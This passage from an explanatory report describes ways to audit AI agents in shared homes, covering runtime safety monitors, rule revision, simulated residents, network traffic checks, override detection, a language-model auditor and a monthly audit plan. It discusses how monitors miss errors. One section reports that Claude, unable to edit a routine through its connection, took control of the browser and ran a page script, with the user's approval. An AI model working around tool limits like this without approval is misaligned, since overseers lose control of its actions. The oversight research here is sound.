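ProbGuard reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It then counts how often each combination of facts led to each of the others in recorded runs. For example, when the stove was off and the agent was in the kitchen, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%. ProbGuard uses these frequencies to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe. If the chance falls below a threshold, it stops the agent or adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

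Wang and Wei tested it on household robots in a simulator, with these results:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent when safety is below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent when safety is below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent when safety is below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings to the agent reduced unsafe runs by about two-thirds, but they also reduced completed tasks by a fifth. The strictest setting was much safer, but the robot finished only about one task in ten, and few households would keep such a robot. The robots ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so a current agent might have fewer unsafe runs to prevent.

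ProbGuard's warning times come from a driving simulator, not a home, and the driving system it monitored didn't use a language model. It warned of a collision up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but at that setting it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. A less sensitive setting warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms. Wang and Wei report no false-alarm rate for the household tasks. They used 30 recorded runs per task, but a formal guarantee for the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000.

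Any system of this kind needs good rules, but the experts who write them often miss things. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that revises expert-written rules using records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The program searches for exceptions that would prevent false alarms and conditions that would catch unsafe records the rules missed. It tests many possible edits and keeps the one that gives the best results.

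For example, a rule might flag any unlocking while no resident's phone is at home. If this raises a false alarm every Thursday when the cleaner arrives, the program might add an exception for the cleaner's code. It might also add a second rule for the garage door, which the first rule misses. A person can read both changes before accepting them.

Ma and colleagues used 191 records of agents running computer code and 100 records of simulated household robots. The experts' household rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 of the 52 unsafe records. After revision, the rules missed three and raised four false alarms, and their F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.93. These results cover all 52 unsafe records, so they apparently include some that the program had learned from. On household tasks held back for testing, the revised rules had an F1 score of 0.842, still much better than the original rules.

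The need for labels is a serious obstacle in a real home, because people may label a record safe if nobody noticed the unwanted action in it. The program would then treat a correct alarm as a false one and weaken the rule that raised it. Labels should therefore come from everyone who lives in the house, and a record that nobody has checked should stay unlabelled.

### Simulating the residents

Some dangerous situations are too rare or too risky to wait for, but auditors can look for them by fuzzing, which means testing software with many varied inputs to find any that break it. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) used this approach to search for unsafe states in a simulated home, with language models playing a resident who keeps changing things.

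The simulation had one room and seven devices, including a heater, an air conditioner and a window. The outdoor conditions came from six years of readings at a weather station in Natick. Every 30 simulated minutes, the model received the time, temperature, humidity and state of each device, and decided what to switch on or off. Once a minute, a checker tested ten rules, such as never running the heater and air conditioner together.

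Without a simulated resident, the home's fixed automation broke only four of the ten rules, and rarely. Adding a simulated resident made violations of all ten more likely. Violations stood out for three rules, which required a comfortable temperature and a comfortable humidity while people were at home, and a closed window while they were away. The automation alone did worst in cold weather, but with a simulated resident most violations came in the hotter months, with another peak in January. A manufacturer that tested only in spring could miss both the cold-weather and the hot-weather problems.

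These results show that automation can look safe until people interfere with it, but they don't show how often real people would cause trouble. Li and colleagues used two old models, Vicuna and Llama 2, and did not compare the models' choices with those of actual residents. Some violations may have occurred because the instructions confused the model, since one of the sample answers in them gave the room's temperature as 0°C and, a few lines later, as 16°C.

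The study tested fixed rules, not an agent that makes its own choices. A manufacturer could put its agent into a similar simulation and add residents who nap, work nights or leave a phone at the office. But a simulation can produce only the problems its designers thought to make possible. A model with one room and one resident has no upstairs bedroom, so it cannot produce the cold-bedroom mistake, however long it runs.

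### Measuring from outside

Network traffic can sometimes reveal actions that the agent failed to record in its log. When a device receives a command over the internet, the data passes through the home's router. Encryption hides the content, but an observer can still see the amount of data, the timing and usually the destination.

For *BehavIoT* (2023), Hu, Dubois and Choffnes put 49 devices in a Northeastern University laboratory resembling a studio flat and recorded their traffic. They performed most of the actions they wanted to recognise, such as turning on a bulb, at least 30 times each. They then left all the devices alone for five days to learn what background traffic looked like. This mattered because, on average, 98.5% of the traffic had nothing to do with anyone using a device. Much of it was regular signals that keep a device connected.

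Hu and colleagues also modelled which events tend to follow each other, for example when a motion sensor triggers a light. Forty people then used the laboratory as they liked for 87 days. The system detected a camera that somebody had moved, network outages and malfunctioning devices without access to the manufacturers' software.

An auditor could compare traffic of this kind with the agent's log and the state each device reports:

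| Agent's log | Network traffic | Device's state | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Door unlocked" | Looks like an unlock command | Unlocked | Whether anyone wanted it |
| No entry | Looks like an unlock command | Unlocked | Another app or person, or an unrecorded action |
| "Door unlocked" | Nothing unusual | Locked | A command that the agent never sent |
| "Door unlocked" | Looks like an unlock command | Locked | A command that failed |

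The comparison is good at finding false reports of success and actions missing from the log. It can't show whether anybody wanted the door open, and it may not distinguish a command to set the heat to 15°C from one to set it to 18°C.

Some traffic never reaches the router. Hu and colleagues did not cover Zigbee or Thread, two short-range radio systems that many bulbs, sensors and locks use. A smart speaker with a built-in hub could send such a lock a command that this method would not record, so an auditor should compare the log with the lock's own history.

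A device's traffic can also change when something goes wrong. *The Forest Behind the Tree* (2025) argues that existing methods record only a device's "first-level" communication patterns, and it deliberately blocks traffic to reveal hidden ones. A system trained on traffic from normal weeks may therefore misread what a device does during an outage, when an audit would be especially useful.

Residents can try a simpler version at home. *IoT Inspector* (2019) describes a free program that monitors devices from an ordinary computer, without a special router. According to New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, whose researchers develop the program, it shows how much data each device sends and receives and which companies the device communicates with. A heavily revised version was relaunched in April 2025, according to the IoT Inspector website.

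With this program, a resident might see that the lock exchanged data at 12:31 a.m. and then check whether the log has an entry for that time. The traffic wouldn't prove that the door had opened. Even researchers find such data hard to work with. *Three Years of Crowdsourcing Smart Home Network Traffic* (Huang, 2022) discusses the project's problems in collecting reliable and accurate measurements.

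### Looking for overrides

An override is useful evidence because somebody cared enough to reverse what the agent did. Software can find overrides by comparing the state the agent left with a later state. *PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a language-model agent that saves battery power on Android phones by changing up to 18 settings, such as brightness and location accuracy.

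PowerLens saves the phone's settings after each round of changes. When the user opens another app, or after five minutes, it compares the current settings with the saved ones. It treats any difference that its own actions didn't cause as a correction by the user and leaves that setting alone for the rest of the session. If the user makes the same correction three days in a row, PowerLens adopts it as a lasting preference.

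A home version could detect the night worker's correction by comparing the 15°C the agent set at 9:20 with the 20°C the thermostat read at noon. Interpreting the change would take more care than on a phone, because another resident, an automation rule or an electricity company could also have made it. Without a record of who or what changed the setting, the software would treat an electricity company's command as a resident's preference.

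PowerLens also counts sessions without a correction as approval, which is risky for an agent whose actions people may not notice. Its confidence in a preference falls by 7% a day and rises by 0.08 with each piece of weak evidence. A first correction starts at 0.5, and the preference becomes permanent above 0.8. If an untouched day counts as weak evidence, confidence after the first such day is:

0.5 × 0.93 + 0.08 = 0.545

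After nine untouched days it reaches about 0.81, so one correction would be enough to create a lasting preference. A guest who turned the heat down once could change the household's settings if nobody touched the thermostat for the next nine days.

Ten people used PowerLens for two weeks. The share of its changes that they reversed fell from 25.7% on the first day to 4.9% on the last. This may mean that PowerLens had learned what they wanted, but the study had no comparison group, and five of the ten said they rarely or never noticed its changes. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses settings whose effects are delayed or invisible.

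Most people in Oregon's winter survey who left the settings alone had noticed no change, so an auditor should not count a lack of overrides in the agent's favour. The auditor should investigate every cluster of overrides, and somebody has to ask people whether they were content.

### Asking another language model

Few people want to read hundreds of log entries, but a language model can do it in minutes. In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, the technology journalist Bhutani (2026) describes connecting Anthropic's Claude to a home system that had built up years of abandoned devices and broken rules. Claude reviewed the device list, read the states of lights and sensors, and suggested changes.

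Claude was good at tracing a known fault. When a new routine failed to turn off a bookshelf light, Bhutani had Claude open Home Assistant's step-by-step trace. Claude found that the routine had misread the state of another bulb and taken the wrong branch. Bhutani estimated that finding this without Claude would have taken hours. In *Weekly Update 513*, the security researcher Troy Hunt describes a similar case. Every Sonos speaker in his house had lost its music services, and Claude combined data from several systems and found that a network filter had stopped working.

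In both cases, a person already knew that something was wrong and could see whether the repair worked. Someone auditing for unnoticed actions has neither advantage. Bhutani doesn't report how many of Claude's findings were wrong or how many problems it missed, so readers can't work out Claude's accuracy from the account.

Two of Claude's suggestions show how an auditor can overlook the same things as the agent it audits. Claude flagged as a problem that a bedroom was at 31.4°C while the air conditioning was idle. That would be a problem if somebody was trying to sleep there, but it makes sense if the flat was empty. Claude also designed a routine that would turn off the air conditioning as soon as Bhutani's phone left home. This saves energy for a person living alone, but in a shared home it would rely on the assumption that the house is empty once one person leaves, which is the same mistake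 that led to the cold bedroom.

A second model helps less than it seems to if both models make the same assumption. Suppose an agent makes 12 mistakes in a month, and the auditor normally catches 80% of mistakes. It should miss two or three. But if five of the 12 come from an assumption that both models share, the auditor catches none of those and 80% of the other seven:

12 − 0.8 × 7 = 6.4 mistakes missed

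Using a model from another company may reduce this risk, but it can't make up for missing sensor data. If the log contains only the agent's conclusion that the house was empty, and that conclusion is wrong, every model that reads the log starts from the same false premise. The auditor should receive the raw sensor readings, the overrides and the residents' reports, and should assess this evidence before it sees the agent's explanation.

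A household or laboratory can test an auditing model by planting ten known mistakes in a copy of the log, such as an "away" setting followed by movement indoors, or a purchase above the spending limit. If the model misses most of them, its report that everything looks fine is weak evidence. Even if it finds eight, its true detection rate remains quite uncertain, because a model that finds only half of all mistakes would find eight or more about one time in 18.

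Fixed rules and language models can also check each other. On Ma and colleagues' household records, a language model given ten labelled examples reached an F1 score of 0.88, not far below the revised rules. It raised nine false alarms and missed four unsafe records. Ten practitioners who compared the methods rated the rules much easier to correct, at 4.83 out of 5 against 2.73 for the language model. A sensible division is to use rules for what the household can state exactly and a model to look for oddities that no rule covers.

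The auditor should work on a copy and have no power to change the home, because an auditor that can rewrite the home's rules could also introduce mistakes. Bhutani gave Claude a permanent access token, and Claude's tools could turn devices on and off. When the connection didn't let Claude edit a routine, Claude controlled the web browser instead. Its typing scrambled the routine's text, so it ran a script in the page to replace the text. Bhutani approved of this and watched every step, but warned readers not to give Claude unsupervised access.

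### A monthly audit for one household

An ordinary household can't run a traffic laboratory or a simulation, but it can combine the other methods in about 40 minutes a month. This plan assumes an agent that acts 40 times a day, four of them on the front door, and a log that the household can filter or export:

| Step | What to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask everyone what surprised them at home, before anybody opens the log | 5 minutes |
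| 2 | Compare purchases with the bank or card statement | 5 minutes |
| 3 | List every unlocking at night or while everyone was out, and every "away" setting followed by movement indoors | 8 minutes |
| 4 | Check a random sample of the other actions | 11 minutes |
| 5 | List the overrides and look for repeats | 4 minutes |
| 6 | Test one situation that could fool the agent | 2 minutes, plus waiting |
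| 7 | Cancel permissions that nobody needs, and write down what was wrong and what changed | 5 minutes |

People should answer the questions before they read the log, because seeing "house empty" there may make them doubt their own memory of being at home. Everyone affected should take part, including a lodger or relative without an account, and somebody other than the account holder should choose the sample. A person who is afraid of the account holder won't answer honestly at a family meeting about the heating, and an outside support service is a safer place to start.

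For step 4, the household has about 1,080 actions a month to sample from, besides those on the door. Picking every 36th entry would give a sample of 30, but the agent takes 36 of these actions a day, so if it keeps a regular schedule, every pick could fall at the same hour. Picking every 35th entry from a random starting point avoids this and gives a sample of about 31. Checking them at 20 seconds each takes a little over ten minutes.

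If all 31 are right, the error rate for these actions is probably below about 10%. That limit is loose, but the household can tighten it by combining months without errors. After ten months with no mistakes and no major software changes, it would have checked 310 actions and could put the rate below 1%. It should restart the count after a new language model, a new resident or a new sensor.

Step 6 produces evidence that a log with no recorded problems can't provide. One person might lie still upstairs on a Saturday morning while the others go out with their phones, and see whether the agent turns the heat down. The next month, somebody could leave a phone in the car, or ask the agent to buy an item just above the agent's spending limit, using a card with too little credit to pay for it. No one should test a lock this way unless an adult is standing at the door.

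If a household notices only one thing in the whole audit, it will probably be in step 1, where asking "Was anybody cold?" takes a few seconds. The night worker is asleep at home on about two weekday mornings a month, and a random sample of 31 from 1,080 actions has only about a 6% chance of including either of the heating changes on those mornings. Even if the sample included one, the entry would look correct.
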